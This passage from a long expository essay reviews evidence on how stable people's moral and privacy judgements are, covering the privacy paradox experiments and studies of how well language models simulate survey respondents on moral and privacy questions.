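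On average, two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time in both studies. Even models of a perfectly consistent person would not agree completely, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule exactly. The researchers therefore invented respondents who always followed one fixed list of priorities, such as choosing the patient who had waited longer and considering dependants only in a tie. Models of these respondents agreed about 88% of the time. The researchers took the gap of seven to nine points as evidence that the way real people decide changes from one session to the next.

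That may be right, but random error could also produce the gap. The invented respondents never made an error. A real person could use the same weights every day but answer close calls inconsistently, so each model would learn from slightly different answers. A better comparison would give the invented respondents as much random error as real people show on the repeated pairs.

Comparing the models makes people look less distinctive than they are. Models of different people agreed 73% to 75% of the time, only about six points less than models of the same person on different days. But the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each. More data makes a model less noisy, which raises the agreement between strangers.

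### How stability limits prediction

On a contested kidney pair, a typical participant gave their usual answer about 86% of the time. If their answers on different occasions are independent, the chance that two of them agree is the chance that both are the usual answer plus the chance that both are the unusual one:

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

So this person would contradict themselves on about one retest in four, but a forecaster who always named their usual answer would be right 86% of the time. Test-retest agreement is lower because it compares two noisy answers, whereas the forecast is fixed. Agreement is lower than *s* for any stability *s* between 50% and 100%, so it is not a strict ceiling on how well someone can predict a person's answers.

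A forecaster first has to find out a person's usual answer. The first column of the table shows how often a forecaster who already knew it would be right. The table also shows how often a forecast would be right if it repeated one earlier answer or took the majority of three.

| Response stability | Repeating one earlier answer | Majority of three earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 61% |
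| 86% | 76% | 82% |
| 92% | 85% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |

Verdicts on the dilemmas were steadier than verdicts on the contested kidney pairs. About 14% of answers in the contested kidney cases departed from a person's usual one. In the dilemmas, 14% of verdicts reversed from one week to the next, but a reversal can occur when either week's answer departs from the usual one. If we ignore moves to and from the midpoint, the same arithmetic implies a response stability of about 92%, meaning that only about 8% of dilemma verdicts departed from the person's usual one.

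Stability varies between people, which raises average agreement above the 0.76 calculated by assuming everyone is equally stable. If stability has mean *m* and variance *v*, average agreement is *m*² + (1 − *m*)² + 2*v*. In the kidney study, the standard deviation was about 0.14, which raises the figure to about 0.80. The calculation also treats a person's answers as independent, which they may not be. People who remember their last choice will agree with themselves more often, and a forecaster who knows what kind of day someone is having might predict their answers with more than 86% accuracy. Later sections cover this when describing how researchers use retests to score simulated respondents.

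### The same choice twice in one survey

People can have new experiences and hear new arguments in two weeks, but they have little time for either between two questions in the same survey. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight well-known political science experiments in thirteen new surveys with 9,472 respondents. When people saw the same pair of options again moments later, they made the same choice only about 75% of the time, halfway between the 50% expected from random choice and perfect consistency.

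This is close to the 76% to 80% agreement over two weeks that the contested kidney cases imply. Much of the inconsistency in moral choices may therefore appear within minutes, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Clayton and colleagues found that conjoint questions produce notably more error than traditional survey questions, probably because people have to weigh several features at once. Even attentive respondents gave inconsistent answers.

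They model the problem as "swapping error". Everyone has a preference between the two options, but with probability *τ* they report the opposite one. Two reports agree when both are correct or both are swapped, so

(1 − *τ*)² + *τ*² = 0.75

and *τ* is about 0.15. If a proportion *p* of people really prefer an option and errors are equally common among everyone, the share who choose it will be *τ* + (1 − 2*τ*)*p*. Every difference between two such shares then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*τ*, or about 0.71. The invented effect of a warrant in the section on choice experiments was 16 percentage points. With this much error, the real effect would be about 23.

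Errors can distort results more when they are more common for some descriptions than for others. Suppose that 60% of people truly prefer a surveillance measure to its rival when it requires a warrant, and 56% when it does not. If the longer description with the warrant leads people to choose the option they don't prefer 30% of the time, and the shorter one never does, the observed shares will be 54% and 56%, and the warrant would appear to reduce support. Clayton and colleagues report that correcting for error usually strengthens results but sometimes weakens them or changes their sign.

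On the project's web page, Clayton and colleagues call much of the variation in conjoint answers "effectively random noise". Like Achen's account of survey answers, their model assumes that everyone has a true preference that errors hide, but repeating a question cannot confirm that assumption.

Noise can also mislead polls, even though errors by many people partly cancel out. Suppose 60 out of 100 people usually favour a new search power but say so only 80% of the time, while the 40 who oppose it always say so. On average, a poll would show 48 in favour and 52 against, even though most people usually favour the power. Something like this could happen with surveillance if committed civil libertarians hold firmer views than its supporters do.

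### Whether moral conviction makes a view last

People who see their attitude as a matter of morality tend to change it less over time. Psychologists tested this in five studies that covered 19 topics, from coffee and alcohol to gun control and same-sex marriage. They asked people their attitude to each topic and how much it was based on their moral beliefs, then asked for the attitude again between two days and two months later. In all, 1,395 people answered both times.

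In the alcohol study, a one-point difference in students' first ratings predicted a difference of 0.83 points two months later among those who moralised the topic strongly, and 0.67 points among those who moralised it weakly. When the researchers controlled for how certain people were and how mixed their feelings were, the pattern remained across all five studies taken together, but in the alcohol study alone it became too weak to distinguish clearly from chance.

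The overall effect was small and varied by topic. It was clear for attitudes to same-sex marriage, not statistically clear for police officers, and reversed for coffee. Topics that most people consider moral did not show a larger effect than the others. The effect seemed to depend on whether the particular person saw the particular attitude as moral. The researchers did not assign moral conviction at random, so something else may have produced both the conviction and the steadiness.

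If this applies to privacy, people who think mass surveillance is wrong in itself should change their answers less than people who merely find it distasteful. The same follows from Zaller and Feldman's account if moral conviction leaves people with few considerations on the other side.

This research provides no direct evidence about choices between privacy and security. The dilemmas and the kidney cases did not involve giving up a liberty, and the 75% figure is for conjoint experiments in general. The American panel after 11 September did repeat questions about civil liberties, but its interviews were at least a year apart and trust in government fell during that period, so people might have changed their answers in response to events. Researchers could fill part of the gap by asking people to choose between the same two surveillance programmes at the beginning and end of one session, and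 again a week later. A switch within the session would almost certainly be noise or indecision. If people switched much more often after a week, something other than momentary error would have to explain the increase.

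## What people do with their own data

Nearly all the evidence so far consists of what people say. Yet many people who tell pollsters that privacy matters to them will give away personal information for a discount or a little convenience, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reviews the early evidence for it. In one study, almost nine in ten people said that privacy worried them a great deal, yet about as many agreed to hand over their name and address to get a loyalty card. In simulated shopping trips, people who reported high concern about privacy disclosed as much as those who reported low concern. In another experiment, people chose between two similar shops, one of which asked for more sensitive information. They tended to buy from the cheaper shop even if it asked for more, and had no preference when the prices were equal.

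Some economists have inferred from such behaviour that people place little value on privacy, and have used this to argue against regulating companies that collect data. They assume that each person places a fairly definite value on their privacy and reveals it through their choices.

### Two gift cards

In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested this assumption in a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Research assistants approached women entering two clothes shops and, as a pretext, offered them a gift card for completing a short survey. One card was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers would link purchases made with it to the shopper's name. The assistants gave some shoppers one of the cards and asked whether they wanted to swap it for the other, which was within reach. Other shoppers read a description of both cards and chose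 one.

| How the shopper met the two cards | Shoppers | Chose the anonymous card |
|---|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card, could swap | 71 | 52% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 83 | 42% |
| Free choice, trackable card described first | 60 | 27% |
| Received the trackable card, could swap | 62 | 10% |

Every shopper in the table could leave with either a $10 anonymous card or a $12 card that was not anonymous. Her choice should have depended only on whether anonymity was worth more than $2 to her, whichever group she was in. Because the researchers assigned shoppers to groups at random, the four percentages should have been about the same. The gap between the first group and the last is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between the two middle groups, which differed only in the order of the descriptions, is less certain (*p* = 0.056). Carelessness is an unlikely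 explanation, because in a fifth group, 96% took the anonymous card when it was also worth more money.

Acquisti and his co-authors attribute the main result to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Shoppers who already had the anonymous card would lose privacy by swapping, while those with the trackable card would lose $2. The order of the descriptions may explain part of the gap, though, because shoppers also read first about the card they received. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor, suggested another explanation to the researchers. People may refuse to sell their privacy cheaply to show that their dignity is not for sale, and refuse to buy it because paying would concede that they were not already entitled to it. On that view, offering someone $2 for their anonymity is a small taboo trade-off.

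A researcher could have reported from the first group alone that most shoppers valued their anonymity at $2 or more, or from the last group alone that nine in ten did not. Acquisti and colleagues put the average value at $1.04 in the first group and $0.19 in the last, assuming that anonymity was worth $2 to everyone who chose it and nothing to everyone else. They point out that the ratio of about 5.5 is well above the average of 2.9 in similar studies of ordinary goods. This comparison is weak, because under their assumption the ratio depends only on the percentage of each group that chose anonymity, and those percentages might have been quite different if the cards had differed by $1 or $5.

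Some shoppers in the experiment seem to have had firm preferences while others could go either way, as with the survey answers that Zaller and Feldman studied. If receiving a card never makes anyone like it less, about 10% of shoppers would have chosen anonymity whichever card they received, about 48% would have chosen the extra money, and the remaining 42% would have kept the card they were given. These proportions come from one mall, one sum of money and an all-female sample, but the researchers report consistent results from survey experiments with other groups.

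### Students, friends and wallets

In 2014, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began a project to encourage its undergraduates to experiment with the digital currency Bitcoin (Stanford News, 2017). *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first version 2017) describes an experiment the researchers built into the project, which gave thousands of students a digital wallet, the software for holding and spending the currency. When the researchers asked students for their friends' contact details, a small incentive sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy.

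The researchers also listed the wallets in random order. A wallet's place on the list affected how many students chose it, and students often chose wallets that conflicted with their stated privacy preferences. Susan Athey told Stanford News that people generally seem unwilling to take "even very small actions" to preserve their privacy.

The effect of the list's order is better evidence that students' preferences are unstable than the effect of the incentive. A reward is relevant to the decision, and a student who reveals friends' details only for a reward may not value that privacy very highly. The order of the list gave students no information about the wallets, unless they took the top place as a recommendation. Responses to the incentive also do not show how much students valued their own privacy, because the details belonged to their friends. The friends lost some privacy without taking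 part in the decision, which makes the trade closer to Waldron's inter-personal exchanges than to an ordinary sale.

Choices about cookies, the small files that let websites track visitors, also depend on how the consent banner is laid out. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin randomly varied these banners. Without any manipulative design, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. When the researchers put some options behind extra clicks, many users switched to whatever was easier to reach. Many others dismissed the banner without choosing, so the default setting applied.

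### Control over publication

Companies and regulators often respond to privacy worries by offering people more control over their data. *Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, reports three experiments with university students that suggest more control can lead people to reveal more.

In the first, 132 students answered questions about their lives for what they believed would be a new campus networking site. They could skip any question. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a randomly chosen half. Students in the second group ran half the risk of exposure but answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. The difference was greatest for intrusive questions, and the second group wrote about as much in reply to open-ended ones. This suggests that the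 second group wasn't just making less effort because halving the chance of publication also halved any benefit of having a profile.

The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied whether professors could see the site. Students answered fewer questions when professors could see it, but the difference was smaller when publication was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues think that feeling in control of whether their information was published made students pay less attention to who would read it.

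In the third, 134 students answered ten questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and the researchers said they would publish the answers anonymously in a research bulletin. For one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. The other groups gave permission by ticking boxes. Any student could keep an answer out of the bulletin by skipping the question, so the boxes added no protection for someone who wanted to reveal nothing. Compared with the group that gave permission automatically, the share of answers that students gave and allowed the researchers to publish was about 25 percentage points higher when one box covered everything, and about 36 points higher when each answer had its own box. In a further group, the researchers also asked to publish each student's gender, age and country of birth, and every student agreed, although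 these details would make them much easier to identify.

Some of this may have been reasonable. A researcher who asks for permission seems more likely to respect a refusal, and a site that publishes profiles by lottery may seem badly run. Brandimarte and colleagues also concede that no objective standard exists for how much the students should have revealed. Their stronger evidence is that the students reacted to the form of the permission but not to the added risk of being identified. Safeguards on surveillance could have a similar effect if the mention of a court reassures people by more than the court protects them. (Both this experiment and the one with gift cards have since become tests for language models, in work by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, which the next section describes.)

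### Whether there is a paradox

Daniel Solove, who criticised the "nothing to hide" argument, thinks the privacy paradox is an illusion. As Cofone explains, Solove argues that researchers have confused general attitudes with particular decisions. Someone who gives a shop her address has judged one risk in one setting, and may still care a great deal about who sees her medical records or whether the law protects privacy at all.

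There is good evidence that people's decisions depend on the setting. Cofone cites a study in which people valued information such as their date of birth about three times as highly as information such as their browsing history. In another, people who considered their age or weight undesirable asked for more money to reveal it. People also care what the recipient does with their data. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* reports that people were reluctant to share data when the possibility of resale was prominent, and that worry about more parties gaining access did not explain their reluctance. Contextual integrity would explain it, since a sale can break the norms under which someone provided the information, even if the buyer does nothing harmful.

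Solove's argument explains the gap between polls and purchases well. It explains the gift card results less well, because people's choices depended on which card they received, even though the setting, the data, its recipient and the sum of money were the same for everyone.

Another reply is that people do not know what they are giving up. A shopper can see the discount but not what a company will do with her address in five years. Cofone contrasts this explanation with the popular view that people give in to temptation, and uses choices about money to show how both could explain the same behavior. People often prefer $100 now to $150 in a year, but prefer $150 in fifteen months to $100 in three months. Temptation could explain the switch, since only the first choice offers money immediately, but so could an unknown risk that the money never arrives.

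Suppose, for instance, that the person promising the money is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or so unreliable that only about 5% of such promises survive a year. The chance that a promise survives *t* years is then

½ + ½e^(−3*t*)

In the first choice, the $150 is worth about $79 on average, so the $100 in hand is better. In the second, the $100 is worth about $74 and the $150 about $77, so waiting is better. A promise that survives the first three months is probably reliable, which makes the remaining wait less risky. Someone who makes both choices may therefore be consistent. Similarly, someone who plans to tighten her privacy settings next month, but decides against it when the time comes, may be unsure what the effort would protect her from.

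The two explanations predict different behaviour when people can plan ahead. People who know they will be tempted should want to commit themselves in advance, while people who are unsure of the risks should want to stay free to change their minds. Cofone put a price on both options in an online field experiment about disclosing information, and participants favoured flexibility. This supports the explanation based on uncertainty, but it does not rule out temptation, because people who do not expect to give in to temptation have no reason to commit themselves in advance.

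In the MIT experiment, giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences, as it should have if ignorance were the whole problem. Reassuring but irrelevant information, however, made them more willing to give up data. Cofone could answer that no notice can tell students how someone will use their data years later. But people also avoid information that they could easily have. In *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, people who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy gave their data away for a small bonus when they could avoid seeing what privacy they would lose. They did not behave this way when both options involved only money. In *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, an earlier version of the study, Svirsky (2018) argues that this shows the limits of two common explanations: that actions reveal what people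 really want, and that people are unaware of what they lose.

People may also give data away because they feel they have no real alternative. Acquisti and colleagues describe a newspaper website where readers could comment only through a social network that tracked them. People also gain little by withholding their address from one source if a company already has it from three others. Cofone cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 81% of Americans thought the risks of data collection outweighed the benefits, and also cites scholars who blame manipulation and unequal power. Resignation could reinforce itself, since people who feel they have little privacy may value it less and give away more. But resignation cannot explain the gift card results, because shoppers could get their anonymity back by reaching into a bin.

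### Selling data and approving surveillance

In these experiments, people traded privacy for money or convenience, mostly with shops, researchers and websites. The MIT experiment was relevant to government surveillance, but each student was choosing a wallet, not deciding whom the government could watch. Nobody had to accept a greater risk of a terrorist attack to keep information private.

Selling one's own data is also a private transaction, while approving surveillance of everyone is a judgement about other people's rights. Suppose Emma would let a supermarket record her shopping for $2 a year, but would also pay $100 a year to live in a country where the government cannot use such records to follow journalists and opposition politicians. Turning down the $2 would not give her that protection, because the supermarket would still have everyone else's records, but a law against government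 access would. She can therefore sell her data and vote for the law without contradicting herself. Her neighbour might do the reverse, paying for anonymity in every shop but approving of a national database because he thinks it would save lives. In the Dutch survey, only worry about other people's privacy clearly lowered ratings of surveillance.

Few people ever make a practical decision about what the government should be allowed to do. Legislators and judges do, but an ordinary voter usually chooses between parties that differ on many other issues. Donations and petitions are closer to a direct decision, and in the pandemic study they matched people's survey answers, although they required almost no sacrifice from participants. For most people, a survey answer is therefore the only direct evidence of their views on government powers, and their shopping habits are a poor reason to dismiss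 it.

The gift card results do suggest caution about such answers. Pew found more support for collecting data when it asked about an existing programme than about a possible one, and people may likewise demand more to give up a protection they have than they would sacrifice to gain it. Researchers could test this by telling one group that the law now requires a warrant and that dropping the requirement would prevent one more attack in a decade. They would tell another group that the law requires no warrant and that adding the requirement would lead to one more attack in a decade. Both groups would be choosing between the same two outcomes, so any difference beyond chance would come from which law they were told is in force.

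## How well language models predict a population's judgements

A government drafting a new search power may want to know how the public will react, but polls take time and money. Some researchers now have language models answer survey questions in people's place. They have compared the models' answers with people's answers on moral dilemmas, consumer privacy, political choices and questions from European opinion surveys.

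### Making a simulated respondent

The usual prompt contains a description of a person or group, a situation to judge, and the questions (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*). For a poll on telephone records, it might describe a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, explain that an agency stores everyone's call records, and ask whether she approves. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Researchers can simulate a poll by prompting the model with a thousand descriptions that together match the population's mix of ages, incomes and other traits.

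Li and colleagues, who turned the gift card and publication experiments into tests for language models, compared four ways of describing a person to the model. The simplest gives only the person's sex, age, education and income. The second adds a life story written by a language model, such as one about a warehouse supervisor called Marcus who coaches his daughter's soccer team. The third also describes the person's general attitude to privacy and computer security. The fourth fits the description to the situation under test, which comes close to giving the model the answer. For example, it might say that Marcus quickly accepts an app's requests for data when the app seems useful.

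A researcher can also ask a model to predict the percentage of a group that would give each answer, rather than each person's answer, or train a model on past survey results to predict these percentages.

### Scoring its answers

Suppose that 40% of people approve of storing call records and 60% disapprove, but a simulated poll shows an even split. Ten per cent of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real ones. This share is the total variation distance, which for real shares *p*ₖ and simulated shares *q*ₖ is

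½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

Whether a distance of 0.10 is small depends on what it is compared with. If 43% approved in last year's poll, a forecaster who repeated that figure would be off by only 0.03.

Correlation is a less strict measure, because it shows whether the model gives higher ratings to the situations that people rate higher. A model that doubled every human rating would still score a perfect 1. For experiments, researchers compare the size of effects. If mentioning a court raises people's support by 12 percentage points, it should raise simulated respondents' support by about the same amount. The strictest test is whether each simulated respondent gives the same answer as the person it imitates.

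### Why published results make a weak test

Language models learn from large amounts of text, which may include the study a researcher is trying to reproduce. Pew published its finding about court approval in 2013, and journalists wrote about it. If a model today produced the same 12-point effect from Pew's questions, it might be repeating the published result. This problem, called training-data contamination, matters most to people who want to forecast opinion on a measure that nobody has asked about yet.

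In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) argue that contamination should pull a model's answers towards the published result. They therefore treat the agreement they found between models and people as an upper bound on how well those models can simulate people. (Stronger models might still do better.)

Only some of what a model learns from old polls is contamination in this sense. A model that has learned that Americans care about warrants can apply this to a new surveillance programme, as an experienced pollster would. To separate such knowledge from recall of old answers, researchers need questions that people answered after the model was trained, or old questions altered so that the old answers no longer fit.

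### A model's own verdict and its forecast

Researchers can ask a model whether it is right to store everyone's call records, or whether most Americans would say it is right. Only the second question asks for a prediction, but many studies use only the first and treat the model's own judgement as a prediction.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much the two can differ. It tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, on stories about someone who witnesses a crime. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the criminal from a stranger to a close relative. The models were asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether they themselves would. The three questions and the variations in the story made 1,296 prompts.

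Every model nearly always answered that reporting was right, with a median above 90% across the situations. The models forecast that people would report crimes much less often, and these forecasts depended heavily on who had committed the crime. When the burglar was the witness's best friend, for example, o3-mini answered that it was right to report him but that people do not, because of loyalty. The models' own decisions were closer to their answers about what is right than to their forecasts. A researcher who used a model's own decision to predict human behaviour could therefore get a very different result from one who asked for a forecast.

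The models in this study forecast what people do, whereas a pollster would want to know what people judge to be right. The study also mixed the two when it checked the models against human answers, because its four annotators said whether each of 80 cases *should* be reported. Their answers cannot show whether the models were right about how people behave.

### Moral ratings when the meaning changes

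In 2023, Dillion and co-authors compared people's average ratings of 464 moral scenarios with those of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model gave its own ratings rather than predicting people's. According to Schröder and colleagues, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.95. This result did the most to raise hopes that language models could simulate human respondents. The scenarios came from published psychological studies, so similar text may have been common in the model's training data.

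To test this, Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words, sometimes only a single letter. A man who cut off a local elder's beard to *shame* him now did so to *shave* him. A campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted ones. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models. One of the models, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments.

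| Who rated the scenarios | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, altered scenarios | Average change in rating between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the man with the razor rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model's rating of the prisoners' campaign also stayed about the same, although people's fell from 2.60 to −1.35. In eight of the 30 altered scenarios, the model's average was on the opposite side of neutral from people's. Nearly 190 people rated each version, so their averages are accurate to about 0.3 points either way, and chance variation among them is not a good explanation for the weaker correlations.

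The correlations for the original scenarios are also less impressive than they look. All 30 acts were clearly good or clearly bad, with no human average between −1.9 and 2.4. Going by the published averages, a rater who gave every good act +4 and every bad act −4 would also have reached a correlation of 0.99, so a model could do as well just by telling good acts from bad ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were also too extreme, averaging 3.8 points from neutral compared with people's 2.9, but a correlation doesn't measure that kind of error.

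People's judgements depended on context that the models mostly missed. A simulated poll with the same fault might show equal support for a search power whether or not it required a judge's approval. But all four models are now old, and later ones may handle such details better. Some of the altered scenarios were bizarre (one involved an elderly mosquito and a lift), although the instructions warned both people and models to expect this. The prompt also showed the models examples with ratings, then asked them to rate each act themselves. Asking how Americans would rate the act might have produced better forecasts.

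### Verdicts that move for no good reason

Details that should make no difference can also affect models' answers. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by putting a short story before a moral question, which was introduced by the word "later". The stories were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, for example about a picnic, getting ready for work or a bad smell. In the clear-cut cases, the model chose between two actions, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring them.

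Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the moral action. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, whose average probability of choosing the moral action in clear-cut cases dropped by more than 30 percentage points. Pleasant and neutral stories also made this model's choices worse, so much of the drop came from adding any story at all. Unpleasant stories made Qwen3-4B, another small model, call everyday actions wrong over 20 percentage points more often than it did with no story. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was steadier, and its judgements of other people's behaviour showed no statistically significant change.

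Some psychologists report similar effects in people, who seem to be less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, for example, but critics dispute the experiments. In a poll of real people, many such effects would cancel out, because some respondents have had a pleasant morning and others an unpleasant one. But in a simulated poll, an irrelevant sentence in every prompt could push all the answers in the same direction. Life stories like Marcus's could introduce such sentences, because they contain many details unrelated to the question.

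### How private people and models consider a text

A model that overstates how much people care about privacy will underestimate their support for surveillance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 13 models and 677 people from 45 countries to rate how private 250 texts were, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The texts included emails, medical questions, confessions and restaurant reviews, and about 55 people rated each one.

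People disagreed a good deal. Overall agreement among the raters was 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most of the models, especially the larger ones, agreed closely with the average human rating but much less closely with individuals. We should expect this pattern from any good forecast of an average.

The models also tended to rate texts as more private than people did. People most often chose 1 or 2, while the models more often chose 3 or 4. This bias in judging how sensitive a text is may not carry over to judgements about who should be allowed to read it. The Dutch experiment found that the purpose of collecting data can matter much more than the type of data.

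### Thirty tests of consumer privacy and computer security

SP-ABCBench, a set of 30 tests by Li and colleagues based on 15 human studies, covers a wider range of behaviour. Four tests compare average attitudes, such as how worried people are about companies collecting their data. Eleven check whether a change in the situation affects simulated people's behaviour as it affected real people's. Fifteen check relationships, such as whether people who worry more about privacy are less willing to disclose information.

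Twelve models from four families took the tests. When the prompts contained only demographic details, their average scores ranged from 50 out of 100 for GPT-4.1 to 64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Versions of GPT-5 averaged 59.9, compared with 57.0 for versions of GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's smallest models beat its largest by about four points. Letting GPT-5 reason more lowered its score slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that capable models may be too careful and consistent to imitate people who make privacy decisions in a hurry.

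The scoring makes this conclusion less certain. For the eleven behaviour tests, Li and colleagues divide the rate of some behaviour in one condition by the rate in the other, so that a ratio *r* above 1 means an effect in the right direction. The score is then

50 + 50 × ln *r* / ln 100

for ratios between 1 and 100, and 50*r* for lower ones. A simulation in which the experiment had no effect at all would therefore score 50. The median behaviour score with demographic prompts was 51.5, which corresponds to a rate only about 15% higher in one condition than in the other.

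The formula does not include the size of the effect in the human study, so it rewards exaggeration. In the gift card experiment, the share who chose anonymity was 52% or 10%, depending on which card shoppers had received. That is a ratio of 5.2, so if the test compares those two groups, the real shoppers would score about 68. A score of 95 requires a ratio of about 63. A newer model that reproduced a modest human effect accurately could score lower than an older one that greatly overstated it. Part of the reason newer models did not score higher may therefore be the measure. (One of the most recent models in the test, Gemini 3.0 Flash, did lead the behaviour tests by nearly eight points.)

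The attitude scores, which are easier to interpret, averaged 66. This means that simulated and human averages differed by roughly 0.7 standard deviations, a large gap. The scores depended on how the researchers described the simulated people. Across all the models, scores averaged 72 when the descriptions included a general attitude to privacy and computer security, and 54 when the descriptions were written for the particular test. One question asked whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. With test-specific descriptions, 754 of 759 simulated people gave the highest answer. With general descriptions, 461 did, and many of the rest gave ordinary excuses such as not owning a shredder.

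On the behaviour tests, the order was reversed, and test-specific descriptions did best. In one test, people decided whether to give false information to a website with or without a link to its privacy policy. Simulated people with general descriptions almost always gave false information. With test-specific descriptions, all 100 did so when there was no link, and 21 did when there was one. Such descriptions may work partly because they mention the kind of cue the experiment varies, but someone forecasting the reaction to a new measure would not know which cues matter.

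Li and colleagues also tried telling the models to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk as busy people do. In the four models they tested, this raised behaviour scores by about three points but lowered attitude scores by about two. They conclude that the instruction moved the models' answers closer to what people do and further from what people say they would do. A pollster forecasting stated preferences may need a different prompt from a company forecasting what its customers will do.

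None of the 30 tests concerns government surveillance or terrorism, so a simulation could do well on them and still wrongly predict which powers people would give the state.

### Six conjoint experiments

Conjoint experiments are closer to the choices a surveillance law involves. Hung and colleagues had five models repeat six published conjoint experiments, on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements, in 13 set-ups. Each simulated respondent had a real participant's demographic details and saw the same pairs of options. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Llama 3. The researchers left out the most advanced models because they cost more and because the researchers thought they might reason at length instead of choosing quickly as people do, so the results do not show what the best models can do.

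| What the simulation had to match | Result |
|---|---|
| How often people chose each single feature | All five models passed in all 13 set-ups |
| Which combinations of features people chose | All models passed in one study and failed in three; results were mixed in the other two |
| The direction of each feature's effect | Usually right for about 70% of features or more |
| The size of the effects | Often wrong by more than 5 percentage points |
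| Effects within subgroups | Less accurate than effects overall |
| Each participant's own choices | No model passed |

The first result is weaker than it sounds because both tests behind it are easy to pass. One test uses the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and sets the limit at 0.3. Suppose that half the measures in an experiment require a warrant, and that people choose 80% of those and 20% of the others. A simulated respondent that chose at random would choose half of each, and would pass with a distance of about 0.23. The other test is a correlation across all features. It tends to be high whoever is choosing, because each level of a ten-level feature appears in fewer of the chosen options than each level of a two-level feature.

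The directions of the effects are better evidence that models pick up broad preferences, since random guessing would get only about half of them right. But the sizes were often far off, even in the study of climate agreements, where the directions matched very well. The 5-point limit is also generous. It equals the median effect in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments, so an error that large could make a typical effect look twice as big or disappear.

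Some of the mismatch may come from the human data. Clayton and colleagues found that people make slips when answering conjoint questions, which shrink measured effects to about 71% of their true size. If simulated respondents had the same preferences but made no slips, they would show an effect of 7 points where the human experiment showed 5. That 2-point difference is well within the limit, so slips can explain only a small part of the errors for typical effects.

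Human inconsistency matters more for the last row of the table, where the pass mark was an F1 score of 0.7. F1 combines how often a model is right when it predicts a given choice with how often it predicts that choice when people actually make it. When people choose between two options about equally often, F1 is close to the percentage of correct predictions. Since people match their own repeated choices only about 75% of the time, a simulated respondent that imitated someone perfectly, including their inconsistency, would barely pass.

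The choice of model also affected the results, often by more than sampling error did, while changing the temperature made much less difference. Two researchers who simulated the same experiment with different models could therefore reach different conclusions about what the public wants, and without human data neither could tell who was right.

### Groups within European countries

Politicians may care more about which groups will object than about the national average. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 12 million published results from about 40 countries. Each result shows how one group, such as women or people under 30, answered one question. The model starts from the national result and predicts how a group will differ from it. Imam founded the company that sells the model. He has not released the model or disclosed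 its data sources, so nobody else can fully check his results.

On recent opinion surveys of kinds it had seen before, Imam's model correctly predicted the direction of 84.3% of the group differences that were too large to be sampling noise. A simple statistical method, which assumed that each group would differ from the nation as it usually had on earlier questions, got 76.8%. Two of the strongest general models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, got 82.9% and 80.9% when given some examples to follow. These scores are statistically indistinguishable from that of Imam's model.

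The gains look smaller when measured by total variation distance, which is the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match a group's real ones. On 278 questions that the model had not seen in training, this share was about 4.5% for the model, 5.1% for the statistical method, and 5.6% for a forecast that every group would answer exactly like the country as a whole. The national result was therefore already close to the groups' real answers, and the model improved on it by about one answer in a hundred.

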